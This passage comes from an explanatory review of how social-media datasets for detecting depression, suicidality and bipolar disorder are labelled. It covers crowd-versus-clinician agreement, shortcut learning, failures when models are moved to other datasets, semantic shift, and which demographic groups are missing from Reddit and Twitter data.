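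Doctors also revise diagnoses. One poster in RSDD-Time was diagnosed with depression "before they changed it to ADHD", and MacAvaney and colleagues marked 16 diagnoses as in doubt for reasons like this. Their annotators agreed poorly about which ones (kappa 0.22). This method misses posters who don't mention a revision, so 16 is probably an undercount.

### What a clinical reader found in PRIMATE

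The worst result is for PRIMATE, a set of r/depression_help posts that crowd workers marked for PHQ-9 symptoms. A "yes" should mean that the post answers the questionnaire's question about that symptom. In 2024, *Your Model Is Not Predicting Depression Well And That Is Why* trained several models on these labels and got unstable results for loss of interest or pleasure, one of the two core symptoms of depression. Its second author, a practising clinical psychology intern, therefore reread 170 of the posts for that symptom alone.

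The intern gave each post three new labels: "mentioned", "answerable", and one recording whether the writer was describing their own symptoms. "Mentioned" meant that the symptom came up, but without enough detail to infer its duration or intensity. "Answerable" required clear evidence. A post by someone who had no drive to do anything counted only as "mentioned", because it did not show that the writer had *lost* interest. A post by someone who used to escape into YouTube for hours and no longer enjoyed it counted as "answerable".

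The crowd's labels for loss of interest had a kappa of 0.09 and a precision of 0.27 when checked against the intern's "mentioned" labels. Checked against the "answerable" labels, they had a kappa of 0.03 and a precision of 0.09. The published scores imply that the crowd marked loss of interest in about 80 of the 170 posts, and that the intern found it mentioned in about 22 of those 80 and clearly shown in about 7. The crowd also missed about 16 posts that mentioned it. The team thought many of the false positives were closer to "inner tension", an item on a different depression scale.

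In 18 of the 170 posts, the writer described another person's symptoms. A classifier that flags the writer of such a post attributes the symptoms to the wrong person, even if it identifies them correctly.

These numbers should be treated with caution because they come from a single annotator. It is unclear how often a second clinician would have agreed, and loss of interest is notoriously hard to identify. The result also does not measure the accuracy of the labels for sleep or appetite. The sample was skewed, because the team kept only posts on which one of its models had disagreed with PRIMATE about at least one of the nine symptoms. But that filter removed only 30 of 200 posts, and even if all 30 had a correct "yes" for loss of interest, precision against "mentioned" would rise only to about 47%.

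Other datasets may well be better labeled. In D2S, a Twitter dataset with the same nine symptoms, a majority vote settled disagreements between crowd workers, and a psychiatrist resolved ties. Two professionals later annotated a sample of it and did not report any conflict with its labels.

Expert labels also change when the definition does. Three clinical experts had already labelled the sentences in the *ReDSM5* posts for the 21 symptoms of the Beck Depression Inventory. The dataset's psychologist then reread all 1,484 posts for DSM-5 symptoms and found none in 392 of them (26%). Much of this difference reflects the Beck inventory's wider scope. The psychologist could also see the earlier labels, which would tend to reduce disagreement. The remaining posts averaged fewer than two DSM-5 symptoms each, and a diagnosis requires five.

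### Experts against the crowd

The best comparison of experts and crowd workers comes from Shing and colleagues' r/SuicideWatch data, usually called the University of Maryland Reddit suicidality dataset. *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (2022) calculated that each crowd rating of a person in this dataset cost nine cents on average. Shing and colleagues accepted only workers with good records who had passed a test on seven clear cases, and gave them detailed instructions about risk factors. Even so, the workers' agreement on Krippendorff's alpha was 0.55, compared with 0.81 for the four experts.

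The table shows how often the crowd's combined rating of a person matched the experts'.

| Experts' rating | People | Crowd gave the same rating | Crowd rated higher | Crowd rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk | 36 | 29 | 7 | 0 |
| Low risk | 50 | 13 | 26 | 11 |
| Moderate risk | 115 | 47 | 51 | 17 |
| Severe risk | 44 | 34 | 0 | 10 |

The crowd and the experts gave the same rating to 123 of the 245 people, about half. The crowd rated 84 people higher than the experts did and 38 lower. Shing and colleagues reasonably note that overestimating risk is better than underestimating it if a human moderator will review every flag. Overestimates are a bigger problem in training data, because a model will learn to overestimate risk too.

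The experts' agreement with each other depended partly on their instructions. The two who worked from the detailed list of risk factors agreed more closely (0.84) than the two who relied on their training (0.77).

### What wrong labels do to a score

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 posts labelled ill and 1,000 control posts. If 200 of the posts labelled ill were written by people who are not ill, and 50 of the control posts by people who are ill, then 1,750 of the 2,000 labels are correct.

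A model that is always right about who is ill would disagree with the 250 wrong labels in this test set and score 87.5%. A model that reproduces every label, including the wrong ones, would score 100% but be right about who is ill only 87.5% of the time. The leaderboard would rank the second model higher even though it is worse at detecting illness, and a team that keeps whichever version of its model scores higher will gradually move towards models that reproduce the labelling errors.

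Small gains on such a benchmark therefore don't show that a model has got better at recognising illness. *Topic-Aware Multi-Task Mental Health Classification with Active Learning-Based Stepwise Relabeling* (Sekaran, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 54,412 Reddit posts and used the name of the subreddit as the ground truth for each poster's condition. One of the five condition labels is Off My Chest, a forum for confessions. The method cleans up noisy emotion and topic labels but leaves the condition labels unchanged, and it improves condition classification by 0.09%.

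### Why more data only cures some of it

Label noise can be random, meaning that the mistakes have nothing to do with what the post says, as when a clerk copying out the labels occasionally ticks the wrong box. If a share *p* of some kind of post comes from people who are really ill, and the clerk mislabels a share *a* of well people and a share *b* of ill people, then the share of those posts labelled ill is *a* + *p*(1 − *a* − *b*). In the example above, *a* is 200 out of 1,150, or 17%, and *b* is 50 out of 850, or 6%, so the share labelled ill is about 0.17 + 0.77*p*.

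That number rises with *p*. Given enough posts, a model trained on the clerk's labels will still rank the different kinds of post in the right order, although its probabilities will be off. With few posts, the clerk's slips can hide the pattern, and a bigger dataset solves this problem. In PRIMATE, a model trained on the dataset's labels agreed with the intern slightly better than the labels did (F1 of 0.42 against 0.37 for "mentioned"). The model may have averaged out some of the crowd's slips, but the difference is small and based on 170 posts.

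The calculation fails when labelling mistakes depend on the text. Suppose the 200 wrong labels all belong to people who posted in r/depression about a husband or wife who won't get out of bed. For posts of this kind, *a* is 100%. Collecting a million more posts from the same forum adds more worried spouses, all labelled ill, and makes the model more confident that such people are depressed. A test set built the same way will count these predictions as correct. Only better labels can remove this systematic error.

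Much of the noise in real datasets looks systematic. Crowd workers who labelled r/SuicideWatch posts overstated the risk more than twice as often as they understated it, and PRIMATE's workers marked loss of interest where it was absent far more often than they missed it. It isn't clear that automatic cleaning helps. *Deep Learning for Suicide and Depression Identification with Unsupervised Label Correction* (2021) notes that Reddit users choose their own forum and may overstate or understate their condition, and proposes correcting the labels by clustering the posts. Clustering can expose a post that differs from its neighbours, but thousands of similar posts by worried spouses would form their own cluster, so their labels might go uncorrected.

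### Clinicians disagree too

One defence of proxy labels is that clinical diagnoses are noisy too, and the evidence for this is strong. Before the DSM-5 came out, its developers ran field trials in which two clinicians separately interviewed each patient, using their usual methods and without knowing of any earlier diagnosis. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports a kappa of 0.28 for major depressive disorder, pooled from four sites with values from 0.13 to 0.42. The kappa was 0.20 for generalised anxiety disorder, 0.46 for schizophrenia, 0.56 for bipolar I disorder and 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder.

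A kappa of 0.28 is low. In a clinic where three in ten patients are diagnosed with major depression, it means a patient diagnosed by one clinician has only about an even chance of getting the same diagnosis from another. The trials' designers had expected lower figures than in earlier trials because their trials, like ordinary clinics, included patients with several disorders and unclear symptoms.

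So the reply is a good answer to anyone who treats one routine diagnosis as the truth, but it is a much weaker defense of proxy labels. Someone who writes "I was diagnosed with depression" is reporting one of these unreliable diagnoses, and the label adds errors of memory, timing and pattern-matching. The clinicians in the trials were disagreeing about patients who had come to a clinic for help, so their mistakes were mostly about which disorder a patient had, or whether it was severe enough to count. Pattern-matching can also label someone who was only joking about baseball.

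The experts' agreement of 0.81 on r/SuicideWatch, compared with 0.28 in the field trials, doesn't show that posts are a better basis for judgment than patients. Shing and colleagues' experts all read the same words, whereas the clinicians in the field trials met their patients on different occasions, and a patient may describe the same month differently from one day to another. Experts can also agree closely about a text that leaves out important information.

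More standardised interviews can reduce the noise in clinical diagnoses. *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders* gave 60 people one such interview twice, and the two results agreed with a kappa of 0.81 on whether someone had ever had a depressive disorder. The study is small, and two interviews can agree and both be wrong. But unlike an interviewer, an annotator who is unsure about a Reddit post can't ask the poster another question.

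## What do models learn when the label is not the illness?

A model can learn the wrong thing even when every label is correct. Training teaches the model to use whatever features separate the two groups of text, and people labelled "depressed" differ from the control group in many ways besides their health. They may post in different forums, in different years or about different subjects, or they may write more.

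### How a shortcut works

Suppose a team trains a simple classifier on equal numbers of posts from r/depression and r/travel. Suppose also that "hopeless" appears in 4% of the r/depression posts and 0.1% of the r/travel posts, so it raises the odds that a post came from r/depression by a factor of 40. "Flight" appears in 0.1% of the r/depression posts and 10% of the r/travel posts, so it lowers those odds by a factor of 100. Someone then writes that they feel hopeless about the flight home for Christmas. Based on those two words, the classifier gives odds of 0.4 to 1, or a 29% chance, that the post came from r/depression. If the team treats the subreddit as a diagnosis, it will classify the writer as not depressed because they mentioned a flight.

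The word "flight" is a shortcut here. Testing the classifier on new posts from the same two forums would not expose the problem, because the word predicts the forum just as well in those posts. The classifier could get an excellent score by recognizing posts about travel, even if it had learned very little about depression.

Choosing controls who post in the same forums as the ill group, as in SMHD, removes much of this problem, but less obvious differences between the groups can remain. Trifan and Oliveira (2021), in *Cross-evaluation of social mining for classification of depressed online personas*, counted words in two Reddit datasets. In the part of RSDD they used for training, depressed users wrote 69,556 words each on average and controls wrote 20,820. In the smaller collection by Losada and Crestani, depressed users wrote about a quarter less than controls. A classifier that learned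 from RSDD that depressed people write a lot would therefore make worse predictions on the other dataset.

Length can also make other features look more meaningful than they are. Some psychologists associate depression with absolute words such as "always" and "never", and RSDD's depressed users used nearly four times as many of these words as its controls. As a share of all words, the difference almost disappears (about 1.0% against 0.9%). But words such as "I" and "mine" made up a larger share of the depressed group's words in both datasets, so at least some of what a model can learn is not an accident of data collection.

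The classifier in *Then and Now* may have taken another shortcut by detecting lasting traits instead of current depression. When Harrigian and Dredze recorded why the tweets that most influenced it looked like evidence of depression, the themes included personality, other illnesses and a tendency to overshare. These traits change slowly, which may be why a classifier trained on tweets from 2012–2015 did as well on tweets from 2018–2021 (AUC 0.69) as one trained on the later tweets (0.68), even though far fewer of the ill group still showed signs of depression by then. Harrigian and Dredze conclude that researchers need to distinguish a classifier that detects a condition from one that detects people who have the condition and talk about it online.

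### When the text supplies its own label

In a circular dataset, the label comes from the same text that the model later reads. Suppose a team labels every post containing "I was diagnosed with depression" as depressed and every other post as a control, then leaves that sentence in the posts. A model that only searches for the sentence will get an F1 of 1.0. The score would be the same if every one of the posters were lying, because it measures only how well the model finds a phrase the team chose.

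Most researchers know to delete the diagnosis sentence, but the problem has milder forms. Trifan and Oliveira collected 491 posts from four forums about postpartum depression. For controls, they took 991 posts from r/beyondthebump, a forum for new parents. They excluded control posts that contained "postpartum depression", "PPD" or "depression", so any post with one of those terms had to belong to the ill group. Before they removed depression-related terms from the data, their best classifier reached an F1 of 0.90, and a keyword search might have come close.

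Labels from human readers are also circular, because readers judge the post alone and the model then learns to predict their judgments from the same post. A high score therefore adds no evidence about the writer's health. That evidence would have to come from outside the text, for example from a survey or an interview.

Chancellor, Feuston and Chang (2023), in *Contextual Gaps in Machine Learning for Mental Illness Prediction*, tested whether a model built on diagnosis disclosures makes sense as a model of mental illness. It scored very well on the usual measure, with an F1 of 0.91. But when they analyzed the material qualitatively, they found major conceptual errors that the score did not reflect. The disclosures represented only a narrow range of people's experiences of diagnosis, which led to paradoxes in the finished model.

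The way posts are collected could cause this narrowing. A search for "I was diagnosed with" finds people who saw a clinician, accepted the result and were willing to announce it. It tends to miss people who dispute their diagnosis, who received three diagnoses before one seemed to fit, or who can't get an appointment. A test set built by the same search will miss them too, so scores on it can't reveal the gap.

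### Moving a model to another dataset

A better check is to train on one dataset and test on another whose makers chose their groups differently, because a shortcut in the training data will often be missing from the new data. In *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020) did this with depression classifiers and found that they performed substantially worse when moved between platforms. Their released code lists two Twitter datasets, including the one later used in *Then and Now*, and three Reddit datasets: RSDD, SMHD and Topic-Restricted Text.

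Harrigian and colleagues also found several confounding factors that can lead researchers to overestimate how well a classifier works. *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* (Nguyen, Yates and colleagues, 2022) lists the factors they investigated: sample size, the ratio of ill to well users, the period the posts come from, the delay between training a model and using it, and self-disclosure bias. For example, if most of the ill group's posts are from 2014 and most of the controls' are from 2016, a classifier can separate the groups by whether people are discussing the presidential election. Self-disclosure bias means that a classifier tested only on people who announced a diagnosis will appear to work better than it would on ill people in general.

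Models also perform worse when tested on a different Reddit dataset from the one they were trained on. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Psychiatric Scale Guided Risky Post Screening for Early Detection of Depression*, note that three of the standard Reddit depression datasets cover different subreddits and time spans and use different rules for deciding who is depressed. When Trifan and Oliveira trained three simple classifiers on RSDD and tested them on Losada and Crestani's collection, the best F1 was 0.49, compared with 0.70 for their best model within RSDD. The worst of the three scored 0.19, below the 0.27 that a program would have scored by flagging everybody in that collection.

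Shortcuts don't explain all of that drop. The best classifier that Trifan and Oliveira trained on Losada and Crestani's own data reached only 0.57, so that collection is hard to classify even for a model trained on similar users.

Nguyen and colleagues ran the most informative version of this test. They trained a classifier built on BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018, on each of three datasets and tested it on all three. The datasets were RSDD, the 2018 eRisk collection and a rebuilt copy of Topic-Restricted Text, which took its depressed users from r/depression and its controls from r/AskReddit, a general question forum. The table gives the AUCs.

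| Trained on | Tested on Topic-Restricted Text | Tested on RSDD | Tested on eRisk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic-Restricted Text | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| RSDD | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| eRisk | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

The model trained on Topic-Restricted Text is nearly perfect on its own dataset but performs poorly on RSDD. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that this is because the control posts come from r/AskReddit. If r/AskReddit has its own typical topics and style, a classifier can learn to recognise posts from that subreddit, which doesn't help it on RSDD.

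F1 falls even further, partly for a different reason. On eRisk, the same model ranked people fairly well (0.84) but had an F1 of only 0.15, probably because the cutoff that suited its training data did not suit the new dataset. Someone with labelled examples from the new dataset could adjust the cutoff, but a hospital or platform that adopts a finished model may have none, so its F1 would stay low.

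### When words change their meaning

A model can also go out of date on the platform it was trained on. *The Problem of Semantic Shift in Longitudinal Monitoring of Social Media* (Harrigian and Dredze, 2022) examines how depression classifiers were affected when COVID-19 changed the way people used ordinary words. Between 2019 and 2020, the main use of "panic" shifted from an emotion to panic buying, "cuts" from physical cuts to economic ones, and "isolated" from feeling detached to being in quarantine. In older data, people with depression had used all three words more often than others, so a classifier would have learned to treat them as warning signs. Unrelated news events can have the same effect. Uses of "suicide" jumped in August 2019 because people were discussing Jeffrey Epstein's death.

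To measure such changes, they used a method that Gonen and colleagues had developed. For each period, software places every word in a mathematical space where words that appear in similar contexts lie close together. The stability of a word *w* is then the share of its *k* nearest neighbours that stay the same:

S(*w*) = |N₁(*w*) ∩ N₂(*w*)| / *k*

N₁ and N₂ are the sets of neighbours in the two periods. If "panic" keeps only 2 of its 10 nearest neighbours, its stability is 0.2. Words like "eat", "room" and "pain" scored high, while the names of video games, celebrities and sports teams scored low.

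Harrigian and Dredze then trained classifiers on older posts and tested them on later ones, with and without the unstable words. On one Twitter dataset, a classifier trained on 2012–2013 had an F1 of 0.70 on tweets from 2015–2016, and 0.78 when they restricted it to the most stable words. Most of that gain came from keeping only words that were common in both periods, which by itself raised the score to 0.775. On SMHD, the score stayed near 0.80 for years whichever words they kept, perhaps because people on Reddit gather around lasting interests while people on Twitter react to the news.

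They also used the classifiers to estimate whether depression had increased during the pandemic, comparing March to July 2019 with the same months of 2020 in samples of about 25,000 Twitter users and 41,000 Reddit users. They counted a person as depressed if the classifier gave a probability above 0.5. Versions of a classifier with different vocabularies had almost the same F1 on historical data as long as they kept at least 40% of the words. But their estimates of the change in depression differed by nearly 10 percentage points in the most extreme case, and sometimes one version showed an increase where another showed a decrease. Two health departments could therefore choose classifiers with nearly equal F1 and reach opposite conclusions about whether depression had increased.

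Nobody knows which estimate was right, because there was no verified figure for those users. Published studies of Reddit had already disagreed. One estimated that depression rose by more than 50% after the pandemic began, while another, of topics in three support forums, found evidence pointing the other way. These classifiers relied on individual words and short phrases. A model that reads whole sentences should be better at distinguishing budget cuts from self-harm, although Harrigian and Dredze cite research suggesting that such models also need updating as language changes.

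The paper also contains a small provenance error. It lists Topic-Restricted Text as having 9,210 depressed users and 107,274 controls, which are RSDD's figures. When Nguyen and colleagues rebuilt the dataset, they got 6,805 and 57,155.

### Taking the shortcuts away

One remedy is to remove posts about mental health from the data, as was done for RSDD and SMHD. The AUCs in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment suggest that this helps. When tested on the other two datasets, the BERT model trained on RSDD lost only 0.02 to 0.04, while the models trained on those datasets lost between 0.12 and 0.32 when tested on data other than their own. But the RSDD model had a much lower AUC on its own dataset, 0.86 against 0.95 and 0.98. The cleaning may not be the only reason for its smaller losses, because RSDD is also the largest of the three datasets, and the other two kept posts about mental health, which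 probably makes them easier to classify.

Liu, Biester and Mihalcea (2023), in *Improving Mental Health Classifier Generalization with Pre-diagnosis Data*, selected posts by date instead. They argued that models trained on self-reported diagnoses tend to pick up open discussion of mental health and miss subtler signs of depression. So they trained only on what people had posted before their diagnosis, when they would have had less reason to discuss their mental health. They tested the models on a dataset whose labels came from a survey, which avoids the circularity described above. Training on the earlier posts improved performance for many types of classifier.

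This approach discards everything a person wrote after the diagnosis, and the diagnosis date is only a rough guide to when the illness began. It also still relies on people who later announced a diagnosis.

Nguyen and colleagues tried to make the model rely on symptoms. They trained nine small classifiers, one for each question in the PHQ-9, on posts containing phrases such as "can't sleep". A second model then predicted whether the person was depressed, using only the nine scores for each post. It couldn't use the topics that are popular on r/AskReddit, because no symptom score represents them. The table compares this model with BERT and with a program that just counts the symptom phrases, using averages of the published F1 scores.

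| Method | Average F1 on the dataset it trained on | Average F1 on the other two datasets |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, free to use anything | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| Nine symptom scores | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Counting symptom phrases | 0.40 | 0.39 |

The symptom model scored 0.14 lower than BERT on the dataset it was trained on and 0.07 higher on other datasets. Almost all of that gain came from the models trained on Topic-Restricted Text, where BERT did worst. The two methods were close when trained on RSDD or eRisk. Counting phrases did poorly everywhere, but it hardly got worse on new data, where it did slightly better than BERT on average.

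Another experiment gives more direct evidence of shortcuts. Nguyen and colleagues added a tenth score that the model could use for anything that helped it predict the labels. For the model trained on Topic-Restricted Text, F1 rose from 0.64 to 0.79 on that dataset but fell from 0.35 to 0.21 on RSDD.

The symptom model still differs a lot from the PHQ-9. The questionnaire adds up scores over two weeks, but a version of the model that did the same performed worse because many two-week windows contained too few posts, so the team dropped the time limit. The symptom classifiers also make mistakes. The classifier for loss of interest had an F1 of just 0.54 on hand-labelled posts, and some of its errors came from posters who had lost interest only in a particular person. The model's main advantage over BERT may be that a clinician can read the posts behind a prediction and disagree with it.

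### Do newer models transfer better?

In the newest test, reported in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, Pall and Yadav (2026) trained four models of roughly BERT's size on 35,556 posts from a combined dataset on Kaggle, a data-sharing site. AUC was about 0.98 on held-out posts from the same dataset. For the three models that had not already trained on the Reddit test data, it fell to 0.64–0.69 on Reddit comments and 0.60–0.61 on tweets.

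The drop in performance probably overstates the problem, because the test labels were emotions. Pall and Yadav counted a Reddit comment marked as sadness, grief, remorse or disappointment as depression, and one marked as anger or annoyance as stress. A good depression classifier should classify many of those comments differently, since a disappointed comment is rarely a sign of illness. They tried merging the categories in several ways and found similar drops, but every version still counted disappointment as a mental health problem. The Kaggle posts were also much longer, averaging 118 words, compared with 14 for the Reddit comments and 19 for the tweets.

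After further training on only 625 Reddit comments or 286 tweets from the test platforms, their models' AUC rose by 0.22 on average. Some of that gain must be recovery from dataset shift. The rest may come from the models learning that the label "depression" now means sadness.

*StressRoBERTa* (2025) describes a general model that was trained further on Reddit text about depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress before it learned to detect stress. The model then scored an F1 of 82% on tweets and 81% on posts from varied Reddit communities. These results show that Reddit posts are useful preparation, but not that a finished Reddit classifier works on Twitter, which is a harder test.

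Larger models fine-tuned for mental health have also done badly on unfamiliar data. *Systematic Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reasoning and PHQ-9 Labeling for Depression Detection* (2025) tested MentalLlama, MentalBART and MentalT5 on DepTweet, a Twitter dataset that none of them had trained on. All three wrongly classified most of the non-depressed tweets as depressed. They missed a larger share of the depressed tweets that had no depression keywords than of those that did, as one would expect if they relied on keywords. But they were also less likely to misclassify non-depressed tweets that contained keywords than those that didn't. Relying on keywords would have the opposite effect, so it can't fully explain the errors.

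*Interpretable Depression Detection from Social Media Text Using LLM-Derived Embeddings* (2025) compares general-purpose language models with conventional classifiers on several public datasets. Without seeing any labelled examples, the general-purpose models were strong and consistent at separating depressed from non-depressed text, but had trouble grading the severity of depression. It makes sense that they would transfer better between datasets, because a model that never trained on a dataset can't have learned its shortcuts. Performance on yes-or-no classification therefore probably varies less between datasets than it used to. It is less clear how much this matters for detecting illness, since a capable model can also score well on a dataset that mostly separates talk about depression from talk about other things.

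In *Learning Evidence of Depression Symptoms via Prompt Induction*, Bao and Otero (2026) tested eight language models on sentences labelled for the 21 symptoms of the Beck Depression Inventory. With the usual methods, the models struggled to apply consistent criteria for most symptoms. Results improved, especially for rare symptoms, when Bao and Otero condensed the labelled examples into short written guidelines on what counts as evidence for each symptom. Because the guidelines come from the dataset's own labels, the models may have improved partly by learning its annotators' habits. A test on the same dataset can't separate that from a better understanding of the symptoms.

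## Who writes the posts, and who is missing?

A model can learn how ill people write only from the ill people in its training data. For most of the models described so far, those people use Reddit or Twitter, write in English and are willing to discuss an illness publicly. Researchers often know little else about them. *Machine Learning Approaches for Mental Illness Detection on Social Media* (2024), a systematic review, found that about 80% of studies gathered their data by convenience sampling or keyword search, and that only about a third reported where the users lived.

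### Who uses Reddit

In the latest Pew Research Center survey, which questioned 5,511 American adults between January and June 2026, 25% said they ever use Reddit. The share varies a lot between groups.

| Group of US adults | Share who use Reddit |
|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 40% |
| Aged 30–49 | 35% |
| Aged 50–64 | 18% |
| Aged 65 and over | 6% |
| Men | 27% |
| Women | 23% |
| White | 25% |
| Black | 26% |
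| Hispanic | 19% |
| Asian | 43% |
| Household income under $30,000 | 16% |
| Household income of $100,000 or more | 36% |
| High school education or less | 12% |
| College graduates | 36% |

These figures include people who only read the site. The audience was also much smaller when researchers collected the best-known datasets. Pew's figure for Reddit was 11% in early 2019, and *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025) gives 18% for 2021 and 26% for 2025. Pew changed its survey method during those years, so the exact size of the rise is uncertain.

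Reddit users differ most from people with mental illness in age. *A Depression Detection Method Based on Multi-Modal Feature Fusion Using Cross-Attention* (2024) cites World Health Organization estimates that 5% of adults worldwide and 5.7% of people aged 60 and over have depression. Very few older Americans use Reddit, however. The two groups probably differ in income too, since depression is more common among poorer people and Reddit is more popular among richer ones.

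Women may be only slightly underrepresented among Reddit's depressed American users. *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze, 2021) cites a survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in which women were 1.89 times as likely as men to be depressed according to the PHQ-9 questionnaire. If the same ratio holds among Reddit's American users, women make up about 62% of those who are depressed, compared with 65% of depressed people in the general population.

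The evidence on race is less clear. The CDC survey found no significant difference in depression between racial groups. Another national survey, using DSM-5 criteria, found depression 1.25 times as common among White Americans as among minorities. Aguirre and colleagues also cite research that found Black and Hispanic people are less likely than White people to receive treatment for depression. Self-report labels will therefore tend to miss more Black and Hispanic people with depression, even if they use Reddit as much as White people do.

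### Nearly 20,000 people with bipolar disorder

For *Understanding who uses Reddit*, Glorianna Jagfeld and colleagues at Lancaster University tried to find out who is in such a dataset. They collected 21.4 million posts by 19,685 people who said a professional had diagnosed them with bipolar disorder. A Reddit profile shows little more than a username and a sign-up date, so the team had to infer users' other characteristics.

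Some users state their age and gender in brackets, as in "[17f]", and a program can extract these. For people with at least ten posts, a neural network predicted both from the way they wrote. Another program classified usernames as masculine- or feminine-sounding. The combined method used the most reliable result available for each person. A separate program predicted each person's country from their words, their choice of subreddits and the hours they posted.

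| Trait | Method | Correct among hand-checked users | Share of all users covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | Stated in brackets | 100% | 11.5% |
| Age group | Writing | 60.6% | 66.0% |
| Age group | Combined | 99.0% | 68.3% |
| Gender | Username | 100% | 10.9% |
| Gender | Stated in brackets | 97.9% | 11.9% |
| Gender | Writing | 84.2% | 66.0% |
| Gender | Combined | 97.0% | 71.5% |
| Country | Words, subreddits and hours | 78.4% | 100% |

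The 99% accuracy for age greatly overstates how well the combined method works across the whole dataset. The team drew the hand-checked users from the 14% who had stated an age or gender in brackets, so for nearly all of them the method only had to extract the stated answer. In the whole dataset, most age estimates come from the neural network, which was right about 61% of the time. A weighted average suggests that the combined method is right for about two-thirds of the people for whom it estimates an age, and it gives no estimate for a third of the dataset. The same calculation for gender gives an accuracy of about 89%.

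The country estimates look less accurate. The program placed 82% of the users in the United States. But when two of the researchers read 100 users' posts for clues, they placed 46 in the United States and 42 elsewhere, and couldn't tell for the other 12. Even if all 12 were American, that would make 58%, close to the roughly 50% of Reddit's web traffic that comes from the United States. Unless those 100 users were unusual, the program probably assigns too many people to the United States.

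This profile of the users is approximate. On average, they were 27.7 years old when they first posted. Of those with a gender estimate, 52% were feminine. Bipolar disorder is about equally common in men and women, but in a 2016 survey two-thirds of Reddit's American users were men. Women with the diagnosis therefore seem more likely than men with it to use Reddit or to mention the diagnosis there. The gender estimates include only two genders, although four of the subreddits where these users posted heavily are for transgender people.

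Participants in clinical trials also differ from the Reddit users. Jagfeld and colleagues compared their Reddit group with 55 trials of psychological treatments for bipolar disorder, which had 6,060 participants in total. In 89% of the trials, the average age was higher than the Reddit adults' average of 30, and 67% of the trials had a higher proportion of women than the Reddit group.

The Reddit users also reported fewer additional illnesses than interviewers find. About half reported at least one other mental health diagnosis, compared with nearly three-quarters of people with bipolar disorder in an international interview survey. Only 3.9% reported obsessive-compulsive disorder, compared with 10.7% in a clinical study. Some of the missing illnesses were probably never diagnosed, and users probably never mentioned others. The team also removed 960 people who reported a psychotic disorder,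 because the DSM-5 rules out having both diagnoses. The rule is sensible for a clinician, but it also removes patients whose diagnosis changed from one to the other.

### From having an illness to being in the data

To appear in a self-report dataset, a person must have the illness, know about it, use Reddit and write about it in public. People drop out at every step, and some groups lose many more people than others.

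Jagfeld and colleagues cite surveys in Germany and the United States in which people with bipolar disorder often waited more than ten years for the right diagnosis. Two-thirds had received a wrong diagnosis, most often depression. In low- and middle-income countries, over 75% of people with a mental illness receive no treatment at all, according to a paper that quotes WHO estimates.

The table follows two groups of 10,000 ill Americans. The shares who use Reddit are Pew's, and every other number is invented.

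| | Aged 65 and over | Aged 18–29 |
|---|---|---|
| Have the illness | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Have a diagnosis | 6,000 (60%) | 5,000 (50%) |
| Also use Reddit | 360 (6%) | 2,000 (40%) |
| Also write about the diagnosis | 7 (2%) | 100 (5%) |

Older people make up 55% of the diagnosed patients in this example but less than 7% of the people in the dataset. Collecting data from ten times as many people would give about 70 older people and 1,000 younger ones, which is the same proportion. A researcher could give older people's posts more weight in training, but each of the seven older people in the dataset would have to count as much as 17 younger ones, and the model would mostly learn the habits of those seven. The researcher would also need to know users' ages, which Reddit doesn't record.

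The rules for building a dataset exclude more people. SMHD requires at least 50 posts on other subjects, which leaves out anyone who joined Reddit only to ask about their illness. When researchers label posts rather than people, a few prolific writers can dominate the data. Jin and colleagues found that in Weibo's autism community, the 9% of users with an explicit disclosure wrote 59% of the posts, averaging 50 each, compared with about three for everyone else.

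### Do models work worse for the people who are missing?

Most of the evidence comes from Twitter and Facebook, because researchers there can more easily find out or guess who the users are.

Aguirre and colleagues examined two Twitter datasets built from self-reported diagnoses. The smaller was the 2015 collection that Harrigian and Dredze later used in *Then and Now*. The larger combined part of that collection with other data and had 1,400 depressed users and 1,400 controls. The researchers inferred each user's race and gender from their tweets, using classifiers that were about 83% accurate, and kept only the most confident predictions. Both datasets had too many White people and too few Hispanic people, even after adjusting for who uses Twitter and who gets depressed. The training part of the smaller dataset contained no Hispanic men.

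In that dataset, a depression classifier had an F1 of 0.77 for White women and 0.41 for women of colour. In the larger dataset, scores were highest for women of colour and lowest for men of colour. It isn't surprising that the pattern differs between datasets, because the groups were so small that the team had to combine Black, Hispanic and Asian users. But in both datasets, scores were far lower for one of the groups of colour than for White users.

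The team then balanced the larger dataset in two ways, either matching estimated depression rates in the American population or including equal numbers from each group. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Group | Whole dataset | Matched to the population | Equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| White women | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Women of colour | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| White men | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
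| Men of colour | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

The gap narrowed mainly because the other groups' scores fell. Balancing meant discarding data, so the classifier trained on fewer examples from every group. Scores for men of colour rose by at most 0.11. In the smaller dataset, errors remained more common for people of colour even when the classifier trained on equal numbers from each group, so a shortage of examples can't fully explain the difference.

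Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024), in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, ran a cleaner test on Facebook. They recruited 868 Black and White Americans, matched on age and gender, who agreed to share their status updates. Participants gave their own race and filled in the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, so errors in guessing race or in searching for diagnosis statements can't explain the results. Higher depression scores went with more frequent use of words such as "I" and "me" among White participants but not among Black participants, who used these words more overall. Several kinds of negative language, such as talk of feeling worthless, were also linked to depression scores only among White participants.

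Rai and colleagues then trained one model on the White participants' posts and another on a similar amount of text by Black participants. The first model's predictions correlated with PHQ-9 scores at 0.39 for White participants and 0.13 for Black participants (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The second model's correlations were 0.20 for White participants and, again, only 0.13 for Black participants. This suggests that adding more posts by Black people would not solve the problem, at least with these methods. Even the correlation of 0.39 is modest, accounting for only about 15% of the variation in scores.

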